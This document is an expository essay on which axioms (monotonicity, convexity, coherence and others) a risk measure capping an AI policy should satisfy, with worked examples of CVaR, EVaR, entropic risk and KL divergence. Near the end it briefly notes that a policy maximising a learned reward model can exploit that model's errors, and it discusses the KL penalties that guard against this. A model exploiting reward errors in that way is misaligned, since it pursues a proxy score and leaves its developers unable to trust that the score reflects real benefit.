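# Which axioms should a risk measure that constrains an AI policy satisfy?

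## Policies, losses and the proposed axioms

A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against their trading positions, and bank regulators use them to set the minimum. A designer or regulator could similarly cap the measured risk of harm from an AI system, such as a delivery robot or a software agent, that acts without knowing exactly what will follow. But many functions could serve as the risk measure, and their values for the same system can differ by factors of thousands. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians who study finance have tried to narrow the choice by proposing axioms, or conditions that a sensible risk measure should satisfy.

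An AI system's losses come from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) covers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards and costs. It defines a policy as a map from each state of the system to a probability distribution over the actions available there. A policy is therefore usually probabilistic, and its results would be uncertain even in a perfectly predictable world. Each action in each state has a cost, and the loss, L, is the total cost of a run, often with later costs discounted. L is a random number. A higher loss is worse, and a negative loss is a gain. Much of the finance literature counts gains as positive, which only reverses signs in the formulas.

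Estimating how likely each loss is requires a probability model of the world, called the nominal model. This model usually comes from past observations or simulations and may be wrong, and its errors carry over into any risk number computed from it. Föllmer and Weber (2015) recall in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the Turner Review, the British financial regulator's report on the 2008 crisis, criticised excessive reliance on a single model of this kind.

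For example, a software agent might have a base policy, a trusted or familiar policy that its designers do not want it to stray too far from. On each run, the base policy takes action A with probability 0.6, at a loss of 0; action B with probability 0.3999, at a loss of 1; and action C with probability 0.0001, at a loss of 1,000,000. B might waste a paid query, and C might delete a customer database. The nominal model assigns each action one certain loss, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

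### Penalising risk and capping it

A designer can use a risk measure as a penalty or as a cap. With a penalty, the designer picks a weight and the system maximises its expected reward minus that weight times the risk, so a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of risk. With a cap, the system maximises expected reward among policies whose risk is at most k. Suppose one policy has an expected reward of 10 and a risk of 1, and another has an expected reward of 1,000 and a risk of 100. With a penalty weight of 5, their scores are 5 and 500, so the system picks the riskier policy. With a cap of 10, it can pick only the safer one.

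Prashanth and Fu study the capped version, which minimises the expected cost E[L] subject to G ≤ k, where G is usually a risk measure of the same policy. One advantage they see is that the limit is often easy to interpret. In traffic control, for example, it can require that a delay stay under an hour with 99% probability. A penalty weight or a coefficient of risk aversion is rarely as easy to interpret.

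A cap on risk is hard to impose exactly during training, so in practice designers may use a penalty instead. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) replaces a cap of k on risk R with a penalty of λ·(max(0, R − k))², which is zero up to the cap and grows with the square of the excess above it. As λ increases, the solution of the penalised problem approaches that of the capped one. At any finite λ, the penalty is almost flat just above the cap. If an extra unit of risk there earns s units of reward, reward minus penalty is highest when risk is s/(2λ) above the cap. A system trained this way will therefore tend to settle slightly over its cap whenever extra risk earns more reward.

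### Five measures of one policy

Five risk measures recur in both the finance and the AI literature. In the table, α is the share of worst cases that the designer cares about, which is 5% here. θ sets how strongly the entropic risk measure weights large losses.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[L] | 100.3999 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | VaR_α(L) = smallest z with P[L > z] ≤ α | 1 |
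| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du | 2,000.998 |
| Entropic risk measure | (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)] | about 172 at θ = 0.000001 |
| Worst case | smallest z with P[L > z] = 0 | 1,000,000 |

The expected loss is 0.3999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or about 100.4, and nearly all of it comes from action C. VaR at 5% is the smallest loss that the policy's loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. The base policy's loss exceeds 0 with probability 0.4, which is above the 5% limit, and exceeds 1 with probability 0.0001, so its VaR is 1. Capping VaR is equivalent to limiting the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, which engineers call a chance constraint.

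CVaR, which bankers usually call expected shortfall, is the mean loss over the worst 5% of cases. Here those are the 0.01% of runs in which the agent takes C and a further 4.99% in which it takes B, so CVaR is (100 + 0.0499)/0.05, or about 2,001. People often describe CVaR as the average loss beyond VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution but would give 1,000,000 here, because the million is the only loss above 1. Föllmer and Weber give a second formula, the minimum over z of z + (1/α) E[max(0, L − z)], which is convenient for optimisation because it does not require sorting the losses. At z = 1 it gives 1 + 20 × 99.9999, the same answer.

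The entropic risk measure replaces each loss by its exponential, averages the results, and takes the logarithm to return to the original scale. For small θ it is close to the expectation plus θ/2 times the variance, as Prashanth and Fu show by a series expansion. It approaches the expectation as θ goes to zero and the worst case as θ goes to infinity. Between these limits the risk can rise steeply, so the choice of θ largely determines the result. The base policy has an entropic risk of about 172 at θ = 0.000001 and about 116,000 at θ = 0.00001.

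### The axioms

Let ρ be a risk measure with ρ(0) = 0, and L and L′ two losses. The candidates for axioms are these.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L ≤ L′ in every state of the world, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) | A loss that is at least as high whatever happens has at least as high a risk. |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | Adding a certain loss c raises the risk by exactly c. |
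| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling a loss doubles its risk. |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′) | The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks. |
| Convexity | ρ(λL + (1 − λ)L′) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(L′) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 | A blend of two losses is never riskier than the average of their risks. |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(L + L′) = ρ(L) + ρ(L′) if L and L′ rise and fall together | Losses that always move in step offer no benefit from combining them. |
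| Law invariance | If L and L′ have the same distribution, then ρ(L) = ρ(L′) | Only the probabilities of the various losses matter. |
| Sensitivity to large losses | If P[L > 0] > 0, then ρ(λL) > 0 for all large enough λ | Any position with some chance of loss becomes unacceptable when scaled up far enough. |
| Time consistency | If ρ_{t+1}(L) ≤ ρ_{t+1}(L′) in every state at t + 1, then ρ_t(L) ≤ ρ_t(L′) | If one loss is sure to look no riskier tomorrow, it looks no riskier today. |

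In this theory, a loss is acceptable when its risk is zero or less, and unacceptable otherwise. A cap at another level k fits the same definition because, by translation invariance, ρ(L) ≤ k holds exactly when ρ(L − k) ≤ 0, which means the loss is acceptable after an allowance of k. The formula for sensitivity to large losses comes from Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, with the sign changed. This condition is much weaker than requiring every chance of loss to be unacceptable, which they reject as too costly for any real firm.

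Time consistency applies to a sequence of risk measures, one for each time t, where ρ_t uses the information available at time t. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls such a sequence a dynamic risk measure, in contrast to a static one, which assesses risk at one fixed time.

The convexity axiom concerns blends that average losses state by state, so an equal blend of a loss of 0 and a loss of 10 is a certain loss of 5. An agent that tosses a fair coin between a policy with loss 0 and a policy with loss 10 instead incurs a loss of 0 or 10, each with probability one half. The coin toss mixes the probability distributions rather than averaging the losses, so the convexity axiom does not cover it. Föllmer and Weber state a separate condition for this kind of mixing, under which randomising between two equally risky options leaves the risk unchanged.

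A convex risk measure is monotone, translation invariant and convex. A coherent risk measure is also positively homogeneous. Föllmer and Weber note that for a monotone and translation-invariant measure, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. This is why definitions of coherence differ between papers. *Ergodic Risk Measures* lists subadditivity and Di Castro and colleagues list convexity, but the two definitions describe the same measures.

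### From bank capital to a robot's deposit

The coherent class is the older one. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. They used these to assess existing methods, including the margin rules of American securities regulators and methods that, like VaR, use a quantile of the loss. Their co-author David Heath gave the practical motive in the abstract of a talk, also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*. He wrote that VaR, the main tool of the time, could discourage diversification and gave a firm no way to divide a risk limit among its activities. Subadditivity solves the second problem because, if each department stays within its share of the limit, the departments combined stay within the whole limit.

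Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity because risk may grow faster than the size of a position. For example, a trader who holds a hundred times as many shares may be unable to sell them at the current price. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, independently proposed axioms for convex measures and connected them with the pricing of financial contracts. Herdegen and colleagues relate that the Basel III accord, the international standard for bank regulation, later replaced VaR with CVaR as the official measure of market risk because VaR failed to capture the size of rare losses. CVaR is coherent, so the regulators still kept positive homogeneity.

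Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, brought the axioms to robotics, where engineers had mostly used expected cost or the worst case. They imagine a government body, the Robot Certification Agency, that decides whether a robot is safe to operate. Before the owner may deploy the robot, the agency demands a deposit large enough to satisfy it that the owner can cover whatever costs the robot causes. The size of the deposit is the risk. An agency indifferent to risk would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the highest possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone arrive at six axioms by asking what rules a sensible agency between these extremes would follow.

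Monotonicity requires a car that costs more than another in both sun and rain to carry at least as large a deposit. Under translation invariance, adding a fixed fee of c to the uncertain costs raises the deposit by c. Under subadditivity, two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure. Comonotone additivity requires the full sum when the two robots always fail together. Law invariance requires equal deposits for two tasks whose costs have the same distribution, even if one task goes badly in rain and the other in sun.

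Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by arguing that multiplying all costs by a constant merely changes the unit of account. This justifies only part of the axiom. Recording the same damage in cents instead of dollars multiplies the losses and the deposit by 100, and nothing real changes. But the axiom also requires a deposit 100 times as large for a robot that does 100 times the damage, which is a substantive claim about risk. The entropic risk measure violates positive homogeneity, yet it also handles a change of units correctly, provided one converts θ (a quantity per dollar) along with the losses.

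By a theorem from finance, the risk measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. These include expected cost, which is CVaR over all cases, and, at the other extreme, the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone list VaR as failing only subadditivity, and the entropic risk measure as satisfying only monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance. They list the mean-variance score, which is the expected cost plus a multiple of the variance, as satisfying only law invariance. But it is also translation invariant, because adding a constant to the cost raises the expected cost by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

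They are less sure of the two axioms about combining losses. For a humanoid robot whose loss is the tilt of its torso plus the error of its gaze, they concede that the separate risks have no clear meaning, because the robot cannot do one task without the other. Later work in the field has taken a similar position. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) presents coherent measures as a well-regarded basis for planning, control and verification.

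### Harms without a price

Before giving the six axioms, Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are measured in money, and the deposit depends on this assumption. They want risk to have a tangible meaning, unlike the abstract cost functions common in control engineering, and they add that using money would help in thinking about insurance for robots. The assumption is harmless for fuel, delay and repairs, but it is a strong one for the many harms people fear from AI systems that have no market price.

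In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) and Lee (Federal Reserve Board) (2026) identify three assumptions behind capital, the money a bank holds against losses. The first is that all losses can be measured in a common unit. One session of an AI agent may leak credentials, misdirect a payment and break a compliance rule, and they see no defensible rate for converting one harm into another; fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". The second is that capital can offset any loss one for one, wherever it arises. Harm from an AI agent is limited by containment, such as human review, permission limits and the ability to roll back changes, and an hour of review capacity cannot replace a missing backup. The third is that a later payment can make good the loss, but no payment can recall a stolen dataset.

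They conclude that a single number is inadequate and replace it with a set-valued risk measure, whose value is the set of all containment arrangements that would make a deployment acceptable. A regulator can see from this set which safeguards may substitute for each other, but no longer has one number to cap.

Irreversible harm is a stronger objection to the deposit than to a cap, because a deposit pays for damage after it happens, while a cap lets the regulator refuse permission beforehand if the policy's risk exceeds the limit. The missing exchange rate is a problem for both. Someone must decide how many units of loss a leaked medical record counts as before any risk can be calculated, and a cap on CVaR will enforce that decision even if it is a poor one.

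When losses are not measured in money, some of the axioms are easier to apply than others. Monotonicity and law invariance require no more than a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Translation invariance requires a scale on which one more unit means the same at every point. Positive homogeneity also requires a meaningful zero, and subadditivity requires harms from different sources that can be added together. A severity score from one to five, like those many safety teams use, supports only monotonicity and law invariance.

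Some recent work still measures losses in money but accounts for them in more detail. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes to price each action of an AI agent and to make decisions depend on how much risk capital remains. Its risk measures are convex and time-consistent, but it does not call them "coherent" because the entropic family is not positively homogeneous.

### Three uses of a divergence

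AI practitioners often limit a different kind of quantity, a divergence between two probability distributions. The most common is the KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities under P. It is zero when P and Q agree, and infinite when an event has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. The formula is the same whatever the distributions describe, and three quite different quantities are all called the KL divergence.

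One is the divergence of a policy from a base policy, where P and Q are distributions over actions. If the software agent in the running example switches to always taking A, its divergence from the base policy is ln(1/0.6), about 0.51. This calculation does not use the losses of A, B and C.

Another is the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones, used in methods that build on the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory that describes behaviour as reducing a quantity called free energy. P is then the distribution of outcomes that the model predicts, and Q is a preference prior, a probability distribution that gives desired outcomes high probability. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) bases a measure of cumulative risk exposure on this principle, and stakeholders specify only their preferences over outcomes. In a simplified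 driving simulation, gatekeeper programs evaluate the risk to nearby vehicles and intervene in a vehicle's policy when that risk is too high.

The remaining use is to compare an alternative model of the world with the nominal one while keeping the policy fixed. For example, P might be a model in which action B, supposedly harmless, destroys the database once in a thousand runs. Föllmer and Weber describe a class of risk measures that account for such alternatives but discount each one more the further it diverges from the nominal model. Measuring that divergence with the KL divergence gives the entropic risk measure.

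Raising the loss of action C from one million to one billion shows how the three differ. The agent's divergence from its base policy does not change. The divergence from preferred outcomes changes only if the stakeholders assign the larger disaster a lower probability in their preference prior. The divergence between the two models of the world need not change, but the entropic risk measure combines it with the expected loss, and that measure rises.

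## Risk measures as worst cases over models of the world

The expected loss of a policy rests on the nominal model alone, but a convex risk measure draws on many models at once. Its value is the largest expected loss over alternative models Q, after subtracting a penalty c(Q) that is higher for less credible models:

ρ(L) = max over Q of { E_Q[L] − c(Q) }

Mathematicians call this formula the dual representation of ρ. Each Q is a probability distribution over the states of the world, and the policy is the same under every Q.

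Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% chance of a collision under the nominal model, with a loss of 100 if it collides and 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is 1. One alternative model puts the chance of a collision at 10% and has a penalty of 4, and another puts it at 30% and has a penalty of 27. Subtracting the penalty from the expected loss gives 10 − 4 = 6 for the first alternative, 30 − 27 = 3 for the second, and 1 for the nominal model, which has no penalty. If these are the only models with a finite penalty, the robot's risk is the largest of these values, 6. *Convex Risk Measures* (Föllmer and Knispel, 2012) compares the alternative models to stress tests that get more or less weight in the measure, depending on the penalty.

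### From the axioms to the formula

When the world has finitely many states, a loss L is a list of numbers L₁, L₂, …, one for each state. Because the risk measure ρ is convex, its graph lies on or above each of its tangent planes and touches at least one of them at every point, so ρ equals the highest of these planes at each point. Each plane has the form Σ qᵢLᵢ − c(q). Convexity alone doesn't restrict the weights qᵢ. The constant c(q) is the largest value of Σ qᵢLᵢ − ρ(L) over all losses L, because that is the smallest constant that keeps the plane from rising above ρ.

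Monotonicity rules out negative weights. Suppose q₁ is negative, and consider a gain of m in state 1 and nothing in the other states. This position never produces a loss, so its risk is at most zero. But its weighted sum is m|q₁|, which grows without limit as m grows. The penalty c(q) is therefore infinite, and these weights never give the maximum.

Translation invariance makes the weights add up to 1. A guaranteed loss of m has a risk of m, while its weighted sum is m times the total of the weights. If that total is not 1, the gap grows without limit for large positive or negative m, and the penalty is again infinite. The remaining weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are probabilities, and the weighted sum is an expected loss.

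If a risk measure is positively homogeneous, the penalty on each model Q is either zero or infinite. This is because multiplying a loss by λ also multiplies E_Q[L] − ρ(L) by λ, so if this difference is positive for any loss, it has no upper limit. A coherent risk measure is therefore the worst-case expected loss over the models with zero penalty, a set that Majumdar and Pavone call the risk envelope. Huber had already proved the same result for finitely many scenarios in robust statistics, where coherent risk measures are called upper expectations.

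With infinitely many states, the argument also needs a continuity condition. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives the usual one, the Fatou property, under which the risk of a limit of losses never exceeds the limit of their risks.

The converse also holds. For a fixed Q, the expression E_Q[L] − c(Q) is monotone, translation invariant and convex in L, and taking the maximum over Q preserves all three properties. A designer can therefore choose a penalty and obtain a convex risk measure from it. VaR has no such representation because it is not convex.

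Föllmer and Weber also interpret the penalty c(Q) as the highest expected loss, under Q, of any loss that the measure accepts. A more lenient measure accepts more losses, so its penalties are higher. The representation implies that the cap ρ(L) ≤ k holds exactly when E_Q[L] ≤ k + c(Q) for every model Q. If the measure is coherent, a policy that meets the cap has an expected loss of at most k under every model in the risk envelope. The cap guarantees nothing about the expected loss if the true model lies outside the envelope.

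### Three limits on the alternative models

CVaR is the largest expected loss when there is a limit on how much more likely any event can become. Let P be the nominal model, and allow every model Q whose density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/α in every state x. For α = 5%, no event may be more than 20 times as likely as under P. The expected loss is largest when the worst states, with a combined probability of 5% under P, each become 20 times as likely. Their probabilities then add up to 1, so all milder states get probability zero, and the expected loss is the mean over the worst 5% of cases, which is CVaR. For the robot, the chance of a collision rises from 1% to 20%, and CVaR is 20. A cap on CVaR at 5% therefore suits a designer who suspects that the nominal model understates some accident's probability by a factor of up to 20.

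For the entropic risk measure, every model is available at a price. The penalty is KL(Q ‖ P)/θ, so each unit of divergence costs 1/θ units of loss. The best candidate for the maximum is the tilted model

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(θL(x)) / E_P[exp(θL)],

which multiplies the probability of each state by the exponential of its scaled loss and then rescales so that the total is 1. Taking logarithms and averaging under any Q gives

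E_Q[L] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P) = (1/θ) ln E_P[exp(θL)] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The last term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The left side therefore reaches its maximum at Q*, where it equals (1/θ) ln E_P[exp(θL)], the entropic risk measure. With θ = 0.05, the penalty is 20 per unit of divergence. The robot's tilted model has a 60% chance of a collision and an expected loss of 60.0. Its divergence from P is about 2.09, which gives a penalty of 41.9, so the entropic risk is 60.0 − 41.9 = 18.1.

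Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces this price with a fixed limit. It is the largest expected loss over a KL ball, the set of all models whose KL divergence from P is at most ln(1/α). Since the entropic risk measure is at least E_Q[L] − (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P), every model in the ball satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ (1/θ) ln E_P[exp(θL)] + (1/θ) ln(1/α)

for every positive θ. EVaR is the lowest value that the right side can take:

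EVaR_α(L) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln( E_P[exp(θL)] / α )

This bound is exact. As θ increases, the tilted model moves away from P, and when it reaches the edge of the ball its expected loss equals the right side. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) describes one exception. If the worst loss has a nominal probability of at least α, the ball includes a model in which that loss is certain, so EVaR equals the worst case.

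Ahmadi-Javid (2012) introduced the measure in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, deriving it instead from Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large loss by P[L ≥ z] ≤ exp(−θz) E_P[exp(θL)]. Setting the right side equal to α and solving for z gives the same expression, and choosing θ to minimise it gives the tightest bound on VaR that the inequality can provide. The paper also showed that a broad class of optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with EVaR.

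For a loss with two outcomes, finding EVaR takes a single equation, which Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, works out. If q is the chance of a collision in the worst-case model, then for the robot

q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99) = ln 20,

and the solution above 1% is q ≈ 0.768. The robot's EVaR is therefore 76.8.

| Measure | Models it considers | Chance of collision in the worst-case model | Risk |
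|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The nominal model only | 1% | 1 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | Any, at a price of 20 per unit of KL divergence | 60% | 18.1 |
| CVaR at 5% | Those with a density ratio of at most 20 | 20% | 20 |
| EVaR at 5% | Those with a KL divergence of at most ln 20 | 76.8% | 76.8 |

EVaR is nearly four times CVaR here, although both use a level of 5%. A density ratio of at most 20 keeps the average log-ratio at or below ln 20, so the KL ball contains every model that CVaR allows. Föllmer and Knispel use this to show that CVaR never exceeds EVaR. The ball also contains more extreme models. In the robot's worst case, the chance of a collision is 77 times its nominal value. The ball allows this because the log-ratio for a trip without a collision is negative, which lowers the average. A regulator who replaced CVaR with EVaR at the same level without changing the cap could make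 the constraint much stricter.

Doubling the loss from a collision doubles CVaR and EVaR, because their sets of models do not depend on the loss. The entropic risk rises from 18.1 to 108.0. Its finite penalty for divergence stays the same while the loss doubles, so the maximum shifts to a more pessimistic model in which a collision is 99.6% likely.

EVaR is coherent and law-invariant, but it fails comonotone additivity, one of the six axioms that Majumdar and Pavone propose for robots. Delbaen proves this using two events, one contained in the other. No single model in the ball is worst for both events, so the risk of the two losses together can be less than the sum of their separate risks, even though the losses rise and fall together. Whether this is a defect is debatable. EVaR gives a discount for combining losses that do not hedge each other, but it does so because no single model is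 worst for both.

None of these measures protects against an event that has probability zero under the nominal model P. If a collision has probability zero under P, a density ratio of 20 leaves it at zero, and any model that gives it a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from P. The robot's risk would be zero under all of these measures, for any α or θ.

### The same formula with the opposite sign

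KL-regularised reinforcement learning trains a system to earn reward while staying close to a base policy. Let π₀ be the base policy, π the policy in training, R the reward, and β a positive number that sets how freely π can depart from π₀. The system maximises

E_π[R] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the objective from the derivation of the entropic risk measure, with reward in place of loss and policies in place of models of the world. The algebra is the same, so the maximum is (1/β) ln E_π₀[exp(βR)], achieved by the policy proportional to π₀ exp(βR).

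Suppose the base policy takes a certain action 1% of the time, that this action earns 100, and that everything else earns nothing. With β = 0.05, the maximum value of the regularised objective is 18.1, and the trained policy takes the action 60% of the time. These numbers are the same as in the robot example for the entropic risk measure, but here the 100 is a gain instead of a loss. The base policy's expected reward is only 1, and a risk-averse valuation of the same reward, −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)], gives 0.20. Both the entropic risk measure and the regularised objective take a maximum that gives more weight to large values, which makes the first a pessimistic valuation of loss and the second an optimistic valuation of reward.

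The optimism is reasonable as long as the randomness comes from the system's own choices, because the system can take the good action more often. The robot's designer can't control traffic in this way. The regularised value can also mislead if it is read as a measure of the base policy's risk. If the rare action loses 100 instead of earning 100, the regularised value is −0.20, because the trained policy would almost never take the action. The entropic risk of the base policy, which does sometimes take it, is 18.1.

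Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, separate the policy's randomness from the world's by letting both the policy and the model of the world vary, each with its own KL penalty. The weight on the policy's penalty is always positive, and the resulting policy is a tilted version of the base policy. The weight on the world's penalty can have either sign, which determines whether the system plans for favourable or unfavourable alternatives to the nominal model. A designer can therefore keep a system close to its base policy and still make it cautious about the world.

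The framework also shows how optimism about the world can enter by accident. Setting the two weights equal makes the equations for the optimal policy linear, so a programmer can solve them by sampling from the base behaviour. But because the policy's weight is positive, this convenient choice also makes the system optimistic about the world. Suppose the system must choose between a certain reward of 10 and a gamble that pays 100 with a probability of 1%, and it can't influence the odds. With β = 0.05 for both penalties, it values the gamble at 18.1, and if its base policy picks each option half the time, it will pick the gamble 60% of the time. It would value the gamble at 1 if the model of the world were fixed, and at 0.20 with a pessimistic weight of the same size.

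Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that the literature has no agreed convention for the sign of the parameter λ. They use the expression −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)] with X as a reward, so a positive λ means risk aversion. Bhole and colleagues use the same expression, but their X is a cost, so a positive λ means risk seeking.

Learning either attitude can take many samples. Mortensen and Talebi study a system that applies the entropic measure at every step and learns from a simulator. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the product of the risk parameter's size and the effective planning horizon, whether the parameter is positive or negative.

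### Distrust of the model in decision theory

Economists reached the same formulas by studying how people choose when they do not trust their probabilities. In the standard theory, a person ranks each option f by its expected utility E_P[u(f)], where u measures how good an outcome is. In the late 1980s Gilboa and Schmeidler relaxed the axioms behind this theory and obtained multiple-priors preferences, which rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of models and are the counterpart of coherent risk measures. The multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent instead add a KL penalty for departing from one nominal model P, so an option's value is the minimum over Q of E_Q[u(f)] + (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P). Replacing utilities with losses and reversing the signs gives the entropic risk measure.

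Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, placed both in a larger family called variational preferences. These rank each option f by the minimum over models Q of E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q), for a general penalty c. The function u represents the person's attitude to risk, and c represents their attitude to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A low penalty on models far from P means that the person strongly distrusts P. The result gave an axiomatic foundation to Hansen and Sargent's model, which economists already used widely in macroeconomics and finance.

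One of these axioms, uncertainty aversion, plays the role of convexity. Föllmer and Weber illustrate it with a world that has two states of unknown probability. One option wins only in the first state and the other only in the second, so a person with no further information has no reason to prefer either. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of winning whichever state occurs, and an uncertainty-averse person likes the coin toss at least as much as either option. The coin toss helps because the formula averages over the coin within each state before it takes the worst case over models. The convexity axiom for risk measures does not cover coin tosses, so it gives no such benefit.

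Another axiom, weak certainty independence, corresponds to translation invariance. Suppose a person prefers an even mixture of X and a fixed prize to an even mixture of Y and the same prize. The axiom requires this preference to hold if the prize changes, which shifts both mixtures equally. It does not require the preference to hold if the proportions change, which would also change how much is at stake. Adding that requirement restricts the penalty to zero or infinity and leads back to multiple priors, just as positive homogeneity turns a convex risk measure into a coherent one. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers as good as an uncertain one. *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* derives convex risk measures by requiring the certainty equivalents of variational preferences to be translation invariant.

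The entropic risk measure has two interpretations. It is the certainty equivalent for someone who trusts P completely and has exponential utility, and it is also the worst penalised expected loss for someone who is risk-neutral but distrusts P. Both give the same number, but they imply different policies for setting θ. If θ expresses distrust, a designer should lower it as evidence for P accumulates, but if it expresses risk aversion, better evidence is no reason to change it.

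A designer may also distrust some probabilities more than others, which is a reason to question law invariance. Föllmer and Knispel report that, under mild conditions, a convex risk measure is law-invariant exactly when its penalty depends only on the distribution of the density ratio. The penalty for raising the probability of a 1% event to 10% is then the same whichever event it is. But the designer of a delivery robot may have estimated the chance of a collision in traffic from millions of trips and relied on an engineer's guess for the chance of a frozen sensor. If both chances are 1% and both events lead to the same loss, CVaR, EVaR and the entropic measure all treat them alike. A variational penalty can be smaller for raising the guessed probability than for raising the measured one, but the resulting risk measure is no longer law-invariant.

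## Monotonicity: whether a safer policy always scores as safer

The worst-case formula for convex risk measures needs monotonicity to rule out negative weights on states of the world. Monotonicity matters more directly to a regulator because, without it, a cap on risk could forbid one policy while allowing another that does at least as much harm in every state and more in some. AI developers often limit a policy's divergence from a base policy or the spread of its results, and either limit can make this mistake.

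### The argument for monotonicity

Suppose one policy has loss L, another has loss L′, and L is at most L′ in every state of the world. The argument that L should have no more risk than L′ assumes that the loss includes all the harm the regulator cares about and that the states include everything that affects the loss, even the policy's own random choices. It also assumes that the risk measure is meant to rank policies by the harm they may cause.

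Under these assumptions, the regulator is at least as well off with the first policy whichever state occurs. She doesn't need to know how likely the states are, so errors in the nominal model's probabilities can't reverse the comparison. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because both cautious and bold regulators prefer the smaller loss in each state. A score that rates the first policy as riskier must depend on something other than harm.

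To compare two probabilistic policies state by state, suppose that the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, which counts as part of the state, and looks up its action in a table. A law-invariant measure depends only on the probability distribution of losses, so the arrangement of the table does not affect it. For such a measure, monotonicity implies that if one policy is no more likely than another to exceed any given loss, its risk is no higher.

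Monotonicity is a weak requirement because it usually does not determine how two policies rank when each is better in some states. VaR satisfies it, yet Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which VaR ranks two policies absurdly. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 have a VaR of 2 at the 30% level. Changing the costs to 1, 1.99 and ten billion lowers the VaR to 1.99. This ranking does not violate monotonicity because the second set of costs is slightly lower in the middle state.

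### Divergence from a base policy

The divergence from a base policy fails even this weak test. In the running example, the software agent's action A costs 0, B costs 1 and C costs 1,000,000. The table compares the base policy with two modified versions of it and gives the KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence from base | Expected loss |
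|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 100.4 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| More C | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 10,000.4 |

An agent that always takes A never loses anything, so no policy in the table can do better in any state. Yet its divergence is 14 times that of the policy that deletes the customer database once in a hundred runs, so a cap of 0.1 nats would forbid always taking A while still allowing the policy that sometimes deletes the database.

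This happens because the formula doesn't include losses and weights each outcome's log-ratio by its probability under the new policy. C becomes a hundred times as likely but remains rare, so it adds only 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046 nats, and the small fall in B's probability offsets some of that. The divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones can also violate monotonicity.

### When the recorded loss is wrong

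Developers who use a KL penalty can reply that they use it to guard against errors in the loss, not to measure the loss. Language models often learn from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy which only maximises this estimate may exploit errors in it, so training usually includes a KL penalty against a reference policy.

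This reply depends on the loss leaving out some harm, which it often does. Suppose the software agent has a fourth action, D, which exposes customers' data. The agent's designers have never seen D do damage, so they have recorded a loss of 0 for it. Every law-invariant risk measure of the recorded loss gives the same value to always taking D as to always taking A. A KL penalty discourages D if the base policy rarely takes it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a related penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward if the recorded reward tracks it well enough.

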